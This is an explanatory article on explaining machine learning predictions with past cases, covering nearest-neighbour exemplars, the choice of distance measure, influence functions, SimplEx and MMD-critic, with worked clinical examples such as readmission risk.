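# Explaining machine learning predictions with past cases in health and public policy

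## What it means to explain a prediction with past cases

Case-based explanation, or example-based explanation, accounts for a machine learning model's output by showing stored records similar to the one the model has just assessed. The records may describe past patients, defendants or families, and each has a known outcome. Researchers proposed the method for neural networks in the late 1990s. It draws on an older branch of artificial intelligence in which programs solve new problems by looking up old ones.

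In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to estimate, on the day of discharge, the chance that a patient will be back within 30 days. The model flags anyone above 30%. A 71-year-old woman with heart failure gets 38%, and her doctor sees three past patients below the flag whom the software presents as similar.

| | The woman | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 71 | 70 | 73 | 68 |
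| Main diagnosis | Heart failure | Heart failure | Heart failure | Heart failure |
| Creatinine, mg/dL (higher means weaker kidneys) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Back within 30 days | Not yet known | Yes, day 11 | Yes, day 19 | No |

The doctor can conclude that these patients exist and that two of them did come back. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, saw this as the great strength of the method, because a user may doubt an abstract rule, but in most applications nobody disputes that the past cases happened. The doctor can also compare this woman with the past patients using facts that the records leave out. If Patient A went home to an empty flat and this woman lives with a daughter who is a nurse, the doctor can discount the match.

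She can't infer a 67% risk from two out of three cases, though. If only a quarter of such patients come back, three picked at random would still include at least two who come back about one time in six, and the software did not pick at random. A close match also doesn't establish what will happen to this woman. *A comparative analysis of multi-level computer-assisted decision making systems for traumatic injuries*, a paper from 2009, notes that treatment can turn out very differently for two apparently similar trauma patients.

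The screen also doesn't show which of the displayed facts affected the prediction. Nugent and Cunningham repeat a warning from earlier work that some features of a retrieved case may be evidence against the prediction, and that a user who sees only the case can mistake them for evidence in its favor. The doctor can't tell whether a creatinine of 1.8 raised or lowered the score. She also can't tell whether Patients A, B and C had any effect on the model's estimate of 38%.

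### The basic terms

Each of the three records is a *case*, meaning a stored record with its features and known outcome. The woman's own record can become a case when the 30 days are up. The hospital's collection of cases is the *case base*. Patients A, B and C are also *exemplars*, meaning real cases shown to explain a particular prediction. Older writing uses "exemplar" more loosely. For example, *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) describes a system in which every stored case is an exemplar.

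A *neighbour* is a case close to the new one under a stated measure of distance, and changing the measure can change which case is nearest. Patient A is the woman's nearest neighbour by age and creatinine, but another patient might be nearer if the measure also included the number of drugs each patient takes. Software can also compare patients by their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that many models use to represent inputs internally. Two patients whose records look quite different can have nearly the same embedding.

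A *prototype* stands for many similar cases. It can be a real patient or a learned pattern such as "about seventy, heart failure, weak kidneys". Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, prefer real patients for clinical work because the software can then display an actual medical record. A few prototypes can't represent every patient well. A 31-year-old woman whose heart failed after childbirth has the same main diagnosis as everyone in the table, but a seventy-year-old prototype represents her badly. A case like hers, shown next to the prototype to mark its limits, is called a *criticism*.

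A *counterfactual example* is a case close to the new one that receives a different prediction. Some researchers call a real case of this kind a "nearest unlike neighbour", according to *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning* (Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues, 2021). A counterfactual example can also be artificial, made by altering the woman's record one entry at a time until the score drops below 30%. The prediction has to differ, whether or not the outcome does. If the model also flagged Patient C, as it may well have, he is not a counterfactual example, even though he stayed out of hospital.

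*Feature attribution* explains the 38% without reference to other patients, by scoring how much each input feature (or each word of a text, or each region of an image) contributed. *Position* (Dodge, 2022), which argues against explaining with cases, describes the difference geometrically. Each patient is a point, and a boundary separates the region where the model flags people from the region where it doesn't. A list of feature influences describes the boundary, whereas exemplars show where the new point lies among the old points but not where the boundary is. Losing the boundary matters because the same distance can have different effects in different places. A patient five years younger would get the same flag deep inside the flagged region, but might not close to the boundary.

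Feature attributions also have a gap, because they don't include the outcomes of past cases. Bektaş and Gönen treat the two kinds of explanation as complementary, with attributions showing which features matter and past cases showing which earlier patients the new patient resembles.

### Post hoc and built-in explanation

The hospital could instead have used a model that finds the three nearest patients, weights each by one divided by its distance, and reports the weighted share who came back. If Patients A, B and C were at distances of 1, 2 and 4, their weights would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the woman's risk would be 1.5 divided by 1.75, or 86%. Had Patient A stayed well, her risk would have been 0.5 divided by 1.75, or 29%, and the model would not have flagged her. The exemplars produce this model's prediction, so showing them is a *built-in* explanation. *CogCBR* presents a system that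 screens people for neurodegenerative disease from the way they walk. The system works in roughly the same way, with votes weighted by inverse distance, and the paper describes the retrieved cases as the explanation itself. Neural networks that predict by comparing an input with learned prototypes are also meant to provide built-in explanations.

Few models in use work by nearest neighbours. Dodge points to a 2021 survey of Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, which did not even list nearest-neighbour methods as a category; by his reckoning they made up at most 3.3% of submissions. A typical neural network learns from the records during training and afterwards keeps numbers, not patients. Any explanation by cases then has to be *post hoc*, made for a model already trained. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe one such arrangement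 as a pair of twins. A neural network predicts the price of a house. A separate program, running on the same dataset and using feature weights extracted from the network, retrieves similar houses with their prices. Only the network predicts and only its twin explains. If the hospital's system has this form, someone can delete Patient A from the case base and the woman's score will stay at 38%. (Retraining the model without Patient A might shift it a little.)

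Dodge concludes that designers should show cases only if the model is a nearest-neighbour model or something like it, because the display otherwise implies a structure that the model lacks. Bektaş and Gönen similarly argue that medical models should be interpretable by their structure, since post hoc explanations are approximations and can mislead. Post hoc feature attributions have the same problem, so replacing the three patients with a bar chart of attributions would not solve it.

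Even when an explanation is described as built-in, someone has to check that it reflects how the model reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, recall that researchers treated attention weights, which language models apply to parts of the input, as inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning. Nearest-neighbour prediction can also be partly opaque because, as Schoenborn and colleagues concede, the user may have no insight into how the software assessed similarity. The doctor could see that Patient A had the largest vote without knowing why Patient A counts as nearest.

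### Faithful and persuasive explanation

An explanation is *faithful* when it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. It is *persuasive* when people find it convincing, which is usually called "plausible" in technical writing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as independent of whether the model was correct and whether the explanation is faithful.

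The constructed patient shows that a past case can be good evidence about a patient without explaining the model's prediction. Suppose the hospital's model starts at 8% and adds 10 percentage points for every admission in the past year. The woman had three, so her score is 38%. The model does not use age, diagnosis or creatinine, but the retrieval software matches patients on exactly those features. Patient A had no earlier admissions, so the model would score her at 8% and not flag her. The doctor sees Patient A as the best evidence on the screen because she was almost the same age, had the same kidney function, and was readmitted after eleven days. But her case is worthless as an explanation of the model's prediction. By the definition above, it is a counterfactual example, even though the software presents it as support.

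If the hospital trained the model on admissions up to 2023 and Patient A came in two years later, her record cannot have influenced the model, but her case would look just as convincing as an explanation.

Running the model on the exemplars to see whether they get similar scores is a simple check that would have caught this problem. Passing the check proves less than failing it, because a more complicated model can give two patients the same score of 38% for different reasons.

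Patient A is still of some use. Keane and Kenny adopt an older distinction between transparency, which is about how a system reached its answer, and justification, which is about why the answer is good. Patient A's return is thin evidence that women like this one come back, so it gives the flag a little justification. But if the doctor mistakes it for an account of how the model reached its answer, she may believe that the model weighs kidney function. She may then trust the model on her next patient, whose kidneys are failing, but who has had no admissions this year and has a reassuring score of 8%.

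Jacovi and Goldberg give a courtroom version, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here because of the legal consequences. They also complain that researchers often conflate plausibility with faithfulness, as some of the literature on cases does. For example, Nugent and Cunningham choose cases that better reflect the underlying model and are, in their words, "thus more convincing explanations". Patient A is convincing without reflecting the model at all, so the "thus" doesn't hold in general.

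The distinction also limits what experiments with users can show. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could tell from the nicer-looking highlights when the model was right, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Better decisions by clinicians are therefore evidence that an explanation is useful, which may be what a hospital cares about most, but not that it is faithful.

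Faithfulness is hard to test directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process, so researchers rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be out of reach anyway, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks, and kinds of input. For example, a set of exemplars might be faithful enough for heart failure patients but not for anyone else.

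### Case-based reasoning and its extension to other models

The practice of looking up old cases began as a way to solve problems. Aamodt and Plaza trace it to Roger Schank's work on memory in the early 1980s, and name as the first such system CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Their survey set out a cycle of four steps:

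1. *Retrieve* the most similar past case or cases.
2. *Reuse* what they contain to propose a solution, adapting it where the new problem differs.
3. *Revise* the proposal by testing it, and repair it if it fails.
4. *Retain* whatever will help with future problems.

Case-based reasoning has four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. A physician completes all four by remembering an earlier patient, trying the same treatment, watching how it goes and learning from the result. Dodge observes that explanation by cases uses only retrieval and reuse. It therefore lacks the revision step, which would reveal a poor match.

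In *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) proposed case-based explanations for models that don't reason from cases, such as neural networks and decision trees. Their method uses the trained model itself to measure which training cases are most similar to the new one. According to Keane and Kenny, a South Korean group arrived at a comparable pairing of neural networks and cases at about the same time, and the paper by Caruana and colleagues reported neither detailed results nor trials with users.

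Caruana and colleagues thought the approach well suited to medicine, where people need to understand the predictions of complex models. Citing clinicians' training and practice, they argued that doctors already reason from earlier patients, so cases should make sense to them. Others have since repeated this argument. Bektaş and Gönen write that prototype-based explanation "resonates with clinicians", but do not test this claim. Lawyers similarly reason from precedent. Aamodt and Plaza describe HYPO, an early system that used past cases to produce and assess arguments for both parties to a dispute.

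The idea that past cases make models easier to interpret is a hypothesis, and for a long time hardly anyone tested it. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found fewer than five that had adequately tested it with users.

The habit may not carry over to cases retrieved by software. In Aamodt and Plaza's example, remembering an earlier patient helps a physician only if important symptoms prompted the memory, "and not the patient's hair-color, say". A doctor can judge this when she recalls her own patient, but for Patient A she has only four fields on a screen and a similarity measure that somebody else defined. A lawyer's opponent can also cite a competing precedent, whereas software that retrieves only cases supporting a prediction gives the doctor one side of the argument. If the hypothesis is right, seeing past cases should help people tell the model's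 good predictions from its bad ones, but if cases are merely persuasive, people will follow both more often.

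## Finding the past cases behind a single prediction

The most straightforward way to explain a prediction with past cases is to retrieve the stored cases nearest to the new one. Software does this in four steps:

1. It turns every record, including the new one, into a list of numbers.
2. It puts the numbers on comparable scales, and may multiply some of them by a weight so that they count for more.
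3. It computes the distance from the new case to every stored case. The usual measure is Euclidean distance: take the difference on each feature, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
4. It sorts the stored cases by distance and displays the nearest few.

Computing and sorting the distances is routine. Choosing the features, scales and weights takes judgement, and those choices determine which patients the doctor sees.

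### Why the choice of distance matters

Suppose a hospital's model computes a risk score as 0.02 × age + 0.5 × prior admissions. A new patient is 70 and has had three admissions, so his score is 2.9. The case base holds two patients, Ann and Ben.

| | New patient | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 71 | 60 |
| Prior admissions | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Readmitted | Not yet known | No | Yes |
| Risk score | 2.9 | 1.42 | 2.7 |
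| Raw distance from the new patient | | 3.2 | 10 |
| Distance using the model's weights | | 1.5 | 0.2 |

Raw distance treats one year of age as equal to one admission. Ann differs from the new patient by one year and three admissions, a distance of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. Ben differs by ten years, a distance of 10, so Ann is nearer. But the model gives one admission as much weight as 25 years of age. Multiplying each difference by the model's weight puts Ann at 1.5 and Ben at 0.2, so Ben is nearer. The choice of distance therefore determines whether the doctor sees a patient who stayed well or one who came back, although the model and the records are the same.

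The choice of units also affects which case is nearest. If the hospital records age in decades instead of years, Ben's raw distance falls from 10 to 1 and he becomes the nearest neighbour. A common remedy is to rescale every feature so that it runs from 0 to 1 across the case base. If ages run from 20 to 100 and admissions from 0 to 10, Ben is nearer, at 0.125 against Ann's 0.30. But if one person in the case base has 30 admissions, Ann's difference of three admissions shrinks to 0.1 and she is nearer again.

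Missing features have a similar effect. If the records didn't include admissions, Ann would be nearer by any measure based on age. Dodge argues that this problem is typical of decisions about people, because records nearly always lack something relevant, and each missing feature can change the order of the neighbours.

### Taking the distance from the trained model

A neural network, unlike a formula with two terms, has no simple list of feature weights to read. Nugent and Cunningham's software estimates weights for the case being explained. It makes artificial cases by altering the new case one feature at a time, and runs the model on each of them. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the artificial cases closest to the new case. The software uses the formula's coefficients as feature weights to retrieve a real case from the training data.

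The weights therefore differ from one prediction to the next. In one of their examples, a neural network estimates the alcohol in someone's blood, which rises for a while after the last drink and then falls. Time since the last drink has a positive coefficient early on and a negative one later. At the peak the coefficient is close to zero, so the software would give time almost no weight and might retrieve the case of someone measured hours later, when the level was much lower. Weerts and colleagues (2019) call the distance measure intuitive but point out that nobody had tested whether it was useful.

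The earlier method of Caruana and colleagues is more direct, since the distances come from the trained model itself. Keane and Kenny describe its use with a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. When the network processes a patient's record, each unit in the hidden layer (the layer between the inputs and the prediction) produces a number, and the list of these numbers is the patient's embedding. The software then retrieves the training cases whose embeddings are closest to the new patient's, measured by Euclidean distance.

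This works because training adjusts the hidden layer to help with the prediction. Differences that affect the risk of death tend to move patients apart in the embedding, while irrelevant differences tend to have little effect. Nobody has to weight the features by hand, and a feature can matter a lot for one kind of patient and not at all for another.

Caruana and colleagues intended the method for decision trees too. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort patients into groups, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction. One natural measure would count two patients as close if they answer most of the questions the same way. If the first question is whether a patient has had at least two admissions, the new patient and Ben go down one branch and Ann goes down the other, however close she is to the new patient in age.

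Later methods mostly still retrieve cases using the embedding but change how they compare embeddings. Plain distance treats every unit of the hidden layer equally, even those that hardly affect the final prediction. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) instead multiplies each unit's number by the strength of its connection to the predicted class, the same correction that brought Ben closer than Ann. The neighbours it finds tend to have the same prediction as the new case, for similar reasons. In one example, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1, and the software retrieves a 1 from the training data that shows what the network confused it with.

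The same method also works with free text. A language model can turn a discharge summary into an embedding, and the software can return the patients whose summaries have the nearest embeddings. This lets it match patients on details that no structured field records, such as living alone. However, summaries may also have similar embeddings because the same doctor wrote them or they follow the same template. And if a different model predicts the risk, the retrieved patients may be evidence about the new patient without explaining the prediction.

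### Rebuilding a patient from a mix of stored patients

The nearest few patients may all differ from the new one in the same direction. In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) propose SimplEx, a method that looks for a combination of stored patients instead. Each stored patient gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. SimplEx chooses the weights so that the weighted average of the stored embeddings is as close as possible to the new patient's embedding.

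For example, suppose the new patient's embedding is (2, 3), and two stored patients, Carla and Dev, have embeddings of (0, 3) and (4, 3). A mix of half Carla and half Dev gives (2, 3). If the model's last step adds the two numbers, Carla scores 3 and Dev scores 7, and their average is 5, which is the new patient's score. The same weights work for both the embedding and the score because the last step is linear. SimplEx only works for models with a linear last step, which many neural networks have if one ignores the final conversion into probabilities.

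If the new patient's embedding were (2, 1), the best available mix would still be (2, 3), at a distance of 2. Crabbé and colleagues call this distance the *residual*. A large residual is a warning that the stored patients can't account for the new one. A list of nearest neighbours gives this warning only if it includes their distances from the new patient.

SimplEx also scores the features of each stored patient. The user picks a baseline, such as an average patient, and the software moves in small steps from the baseline to the stored patient, adding up how far each feature shifts the embedding. The score is positive if the feature shifts the embedding towards the new patient's and negative if it shifts it away. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in the stored images. Blacking out only a few damaged the reconstruction more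 than blacking out pixels chosen by integrated gradients, an established feature attribution method. With more pixels, the two methods did about equally well.

For their main medical test, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using data on 240,486 American patients. By mixing patients from a random stored set of only 100, they could rebuild other patients' embeddings and scores almost perfectly, and accuracy levelled off once each mix used about five patients. Averaging the nearest neighbours was less accurate. Accuracy peaked at a small number of neighbours and then fell, because each extra neighbour counted towards the average whether or not it was relevant.

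They then applied the American model to British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. They ranked 100 British and 100 American patients by their residual, which measures how badly a set of stored American patients reconstructed each one. This ranking separated the British patients from the American ones more reliably than the nearest-neighbour methods did, though not perfectly, since some patients from the two countries were alike. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere could use the residual to find patients for whom the model is extrapolating.

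In one example, the model made a wrong prediction for a British patient. The prediction looked sound when it was rebuilt from American patients, because the ones used were very similar to him and the model had been right about all of them. It looked doubtful when it was rebuilt from British patients, because the model had been wrong about the most heavily weighted one. This is a good argument for drawing cases from the hospital where the doctor works, but it is one of two examples the researchers picked and doesn't show how often a doctor would catch an error this way.

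SimplEx lets users choose any set of stored patients, including a doctor's own, so Carla and Dev may not have been in the training data. Their weights of one half describe where the new patient lies in the embedding, not how much either of them affected the model. Different mixes of patients can also give the same reconstruction, so the doctor may be seeing only one of several equally good answers.

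### Influence functions

To find out which training cases affected a prediction, one could remove a case, retrain the model, and see what changes. Doing this for every case is usually far too slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the answer without retraining. Their question was how the model's *loss* on a new case (a number for how wrong the prediction is) would change if a training case had counted slightly more. The formula is:

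I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- z is the training case, and z′ is the new case, each with its outcome.
- L(z) and L(z′) are the model's losses on the two cases.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change for a small increase in each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets).
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training cases curves as the parameters change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
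- The raised T turns the first list on its side, so that the multiplication produces a single number.

A positive result I means that giving the training case more weight would increase the loss on the new case. Removing one of the n training cases changes its weight by −1/n, so the estimated change in the loss is −I/n.

For example, suppose a model predicts a stay of 6 days for everyone, the average of 100 past patients, and a new patient stays 5 days. If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient is the prediction minus the actual stay, and H is 1. For a past patient who stayed 26 days, I is −(6 − 5) × (6 − 26), or 20, so the formula estimates that removing him would lower the loss by 0.2. Actually removing him lowers the average to 5.8 days and the loss by 0.18, which is close to the estimate. For a past patient who stayed 5 days, I is −1, so removing her would raise the loss by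 only 0.01. The patient who stayed 26 days therefore has twenty times the influence of the one whose stay matched the new patient's exactly.

Koh and Liang give two reasons why influence differs from similarity. A case that the model fits badly has a large gradient, so it can have a large effect, as the 26-day patient does. A case also has more influence if it changes the parameters in a direction that few other cases constrain. They compared a neural network with a simpler model on the task of distinguishing photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. In the simpler model, influence fell as the distance between images grew, and nearby images of fish mostly helped to classify a fish while nearby images of dogs mostly made errors more likely. In the neural network, some of the most helpful images for recognising a particular fish were of dogs that looked nothing like it.

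They also tested the method on hospital readmission, with 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted within 30 days. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving those three and one other, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. Inspecting its coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when they computed influence for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times more influential than any other patient. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the fault, but a developer investigating the same errors would at least have had a short list of records to check.

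The formula assumes that training has found the best possible parameters and that the loss has a single smooth minimum, which is generally false for neural networks. Koh and Liang checked the estimates against retraining on handwritten digits. The estimates closely matched the retraining results for a simple model, and had a correlation of 0.86 with them for a neural network that had not finished training. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large models. The method estimates the effect of small changes, and Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital.

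Computing the loss for a new patient also requires an outcome that nobody knows yet. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) measures the loss against the model's own prediction instead. With the sign reversed, a positive score means that removing the training case would make the model less confident in that prediction. This can explain a prediction as soon as the model makes it, but a doctor may not know how to use the explanation. If the most influential training case is a child with a different disease, the doctor can learn something about the model from his record, but almost nothing about the new patient.

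*Representer points* combine influence and similarity. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies an older theorem to the last layer of a neural network. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, gives the result as f(x) = Σ αᵢκ(x, xᵢ), where f(x) is the model's score for the new case x and the sum runs over all the training cases xᵢ. κ measures how well the embeddings of x and xᵢ align, and αᵢ is the weight of the training case, which is generally larger if the model still fits that case badly. A training case therefore contributes a lot only if it has a large weight and its embedding aligns with that of the new case. The result holds only if training penalises large weights in the last layer and has reached a stationary point, where small changes to that layer no longer affect the penalised loss. According to the survey, developers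 can meet these conditions after training with little change to the predictions, and the method finds mislabelled data about as well as influence functions do. But Crabbé and colleagues found that it reproduced a model's scores very badly from a limited set of stored cases, perhaps because the theorem needs the sum over all the training cases.

### Models that predict from similar patients

None of this is necessary if the prediction is itself a summary of the neighbours. *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes such a model, built from the records of 10,059 patients at a public clinic in Singapore. The patients had one or more of diabetes, high blood pressure and unhealthy blood fats, and about a quarter developed complications of the eyes, feet, kidneys, heart or blood vessels within five years. For a new patient,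 the model finds the ten most similar past patients across 69 variables and reports the share who had a complication as the predicted risk, so four out of ten gives a risk of 40%.

The researchers trained the model on 7,041 patients and tested it on 3,018. They compared it with three standard methods by AUROC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had a complication than for a random one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

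| Model | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.766 | 0.746–0.785 |
| Random forest | 0.764 | 0.744–0.784 |
| Ten similar patients, weights set by clinicians | 0.718 | 0.697–0.739 |
| Logistic regression | 0.695 | 0.672–0.718 |
| Ten similar patients, no weights | 0.688 | 0.667–0.709 |

Fang and colleagues' model did about as well as logistic regression, but the two strongest methods were clearly better. They call their model comparable to the others, though they acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Part of the gap may be due to the model's coarse output, since ten equally weighted neighbours can produce only eleven different risks.

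Three clinicians set the weights by rating the importance of each variable from 1 to 10. They gave 10 to the number of years with each condition, 5 to age, and 1 to the dose of each individual drug. Because the formula squares the weighted differences, a variable rated 10 counts four times as much as one rated 5. This helps explain why, in the researchers' demonstration, a 59-year-old was among the ten patients most similar to a man of 40. The two had lived with their conditions for about the same time.

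Missing data can also create false matches. More than three quarters of the patients had no result for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the researchers filled in a normal value. Most of these patients didn't have diabetes, so they didn't need the test. But a diabetic patient without a result would appear to have well-controlled blood sugar, and would match other untested patients on HbA1c.

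Fang and colleagues suggest that models like theirs may need less scrutiny before use, because the risk describes what happened to similar patients and is not a forecast for this one. That seems wrong, because in their own demonstration the doctor uses the 40% figure to persuade the patient to control his blood sugar, which only makes sense if it is a forecast.

*Localized models* are a compromise between the two approaches. The software retrieves a larger group of similar patients, perhaps several hundred, and fits a simple statistical model to that group alone. The doctor can inspect both the group and the coefficients, which show how each factor relates to the outcome among patients like hers. For example, if age makes no difference among people with three recent admissions, its coefficient will be near zero, regardless of its effect across the whole hospital.

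*Clinical prediction with localized modeling using similarity-based cohorts* (Cohen, McCall-Junkin and Brunson, 2024) reviews 27 studies of this kind, published between 1997 and 2022. Several research groups seem to have invented the approach independently under different names. The review concludes that localized models could improve accuracy while remaining interpretable, but that researchers still need to compare them rigorously with other methods and reduce the computation they require. It also notes that researchers disagree about how to measure similarity between patients and have rarely compared the many proposed measures systematically. The problem with Ann and Ben therefore remains unsolved even for models that predict from neighbours.

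### Choosing what to display

After the software ranks the stored cases, someone has to decide which ones the doctor sees. The simplest choice is to show only the nearest case, but *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) reports that this has shortcomings and argues for selecting cases by how useful they are as explanations. Showing more cases gives only a rough idea of how common an outcome is. If ten cases were a random sample of similar patients and four had a complication, the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%.

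Dodge distinguishes three ways to choose which past cases to show: all those within a fixed distance of the new case, the nearest few whatever their label, or the nearest few with one particular label. A fixed distance may return no cases for an unusual patient, which is useful to know. A fixed number always returns some, however dissimilar, so the display ought to include the distances or a warning. Fang and colleagues recommend that the software tell the user when a patient has too few similar cases for the model to apply.

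Showing only cases that share the predicted outcome is riskier, because it hides the evidence against the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a patient will be readmitted, but only three of the ten most similar past patients were. If the software retrieves only readmitted patients and displays three, the doctor sees three similar patients who were all readmitted, just as she would if all ten had been. In a large case base, the software can nearly always find three cases that agree with the prediction.

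Similar past cases sometimes contradict the prediction. Dodge reports that in earlier work on predicting reoffending, for 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label. He calls these explanations self-refuting and counts them against the whole method. But a doctor or judge has good reason to want to know when most similar people had the other outcome. The conflict is a reason to look more closely at the prediction, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong, particularly if there are only a few neighbours. The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that measures how well the data support a prediction by the share of neighbours in the expected class.

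Filtering by the model's prediction is different from filtering by the outcome. A past patient whom the model flagged but who stayed well has the same prediction as the new patient, even though the model was wrong about them. In the British example from Crabbé and colleagues, a patient like this gave the doctor grounds for doubt. Software that filters by prediction can still show such patients, as long as it displays their outcomes.

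Software can also hide disagreement less obviously, through its choice of how many cases to show. The preprint *Evidence-based XAI of clinical decision support systems for differential diagnosis* (Miyachi, Ishii and Torigoe, 2024) uses published case reports to explain a neural network that ranks possible diagnoses. For each patient, the software ranks the diagnoses using the nearest case, then the nearest two, and so on up to ten, and keeps the number of cases that gives the ranking closest to the network's. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised agreement about the top-ranked diagnosis from at most 0.70 to 0.87. Some increase was inevitable, because the software chooses the number of cases to maximize agreement with the network. If the nearest case supports the network's ranking and the next nine don't, the doctor may see only the nearest case.

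A doctor can also filter cases herself. In the demonstration by Fang and colleagues, the doctor sees all ten patients, colour-coded by outcome, and can open a timeline for any of them. She chooses the 59-year-old, who started insulin and avoided complications, to encourage the 40-year-old to do the same. The researchers add that she could instead warn him with the case of a patient who did badly. Either story may be good for him to hear, but she has picked it to persuade him. One patient who did well on insulin is also weak evidence that the insulin was the reason.

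Finally, the display can show how each past case differs from the new one and how each difference affects the score. Nugent and Cunningham recommend ranking the features by their effect on the particular prediction and showing whether each effect is positive or negative. An earlier system they discuss estimated these effects from one statistical model of the whole dataset, which can be wrong for an individual case if the features interact. With effects estimated for the new case, Ben's entry would show that he is ten years younger, which lowers his score by 0.2, and has had the same number of admissions. Ann's would show that she is a year older, which adds 0.02, and has had three fewer admissions, which subtracts 1.5. The doctor could then see that Ann is a poor match, even if the software had ranked her first.

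## Choosing a few cases to represent a whole dataset

Ann and Ben help a doctor judge a single prediction. An official who pays for the hospital's model, or an auditor who checks it, may instead want to know what the 10,000 patients in the case base look like, or the 2,000 whom the model flagged last year. Reading 2,000 records would take too long, and averages can mislead. If half of the flagged patients are about 30 and half are about 70, their average age is about 50, but none of them is close to that age. A few well-chosen patients would show both groups.

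Choosing cases at random is unreliable. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample of ten will include nobody from it about 60% of the time. Older methods choose more deliberately. K-medoids, a clustering method, chooses cases so that every record is as close as possible to one of them. A method that Bien and Tibshirani proposed in 2011 also considers outcomes. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes it, each chosen case, or prototype, covers the cases near it. The method chooses prototypes so that few cases lack a nearby prototype with the same outcome and few are covered by one with a different outcome, while keeping the number of prototypes low.

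### MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that prototypes are rarely enough on their own. People tend to over-generalize from typical examples, so they also need to see what those examples leave out. The paper's method, MMD-critic, first picks prototypes that match the dataset as a whole, then picks "criticisms", which are cases from the parts of the dataset that the prototypes match worst.

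MMD stands for *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of how much two collections of cases differ. It requires a similarity score for every pair of cases, which statisticians call a kernel. A common choice gives 1 to identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. To get the squared discrepancy, the software adds the average similarity within the dataset to the average similarity among the prototypes, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the dataset and the prototypes:

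MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

- x₁ to xₙ are the n cases in the dataset.
- z₁ to zₘ are the m prototypes.
- k is the similarity between two cases, and each sum runs over all pairs.

The middle term favours prototypes that resemble many cases. The last term penalizes prototypes that resemble each other.

Suppose a case base holds six patients, four of type X (elderly, with heart failure) and two of type Y (young, with asthma). Similarity is 1 within a type and 0 across types. Of the 36 ordered pairs, including each patient paired with themselves, 20 have a similarity of 1, so the first term is 20/36, or 0.556. If the only prototype is of type X, the middle term is 2 × 4/6, or 1.333, and the last term is 1. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.556 − 1.333 + 1, or 0.222.

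| Prototypes | Share of type X (dataset: 67%) | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0.222 |
| X, X | 100% | 0.222 |
| X, Y | 50% | 0.056 |
| X, X, Y | 67% | 0 |

A second X alone doesn't reduce the discrepancy, because the prototypes still leave out the asthma patients. Two Xs and a Y have the same mix as the dataset, so the discrepancy disappears.

The software can't try every combination, since there are more than 10³³ ways to choose ten patients from 10,000. So it uses a *greedy* search, which starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds whichever case lowers the discrepancy most. In this example, it first adds an X (a Y would have given a discrepancy of 0.889), then a Y, then another X.

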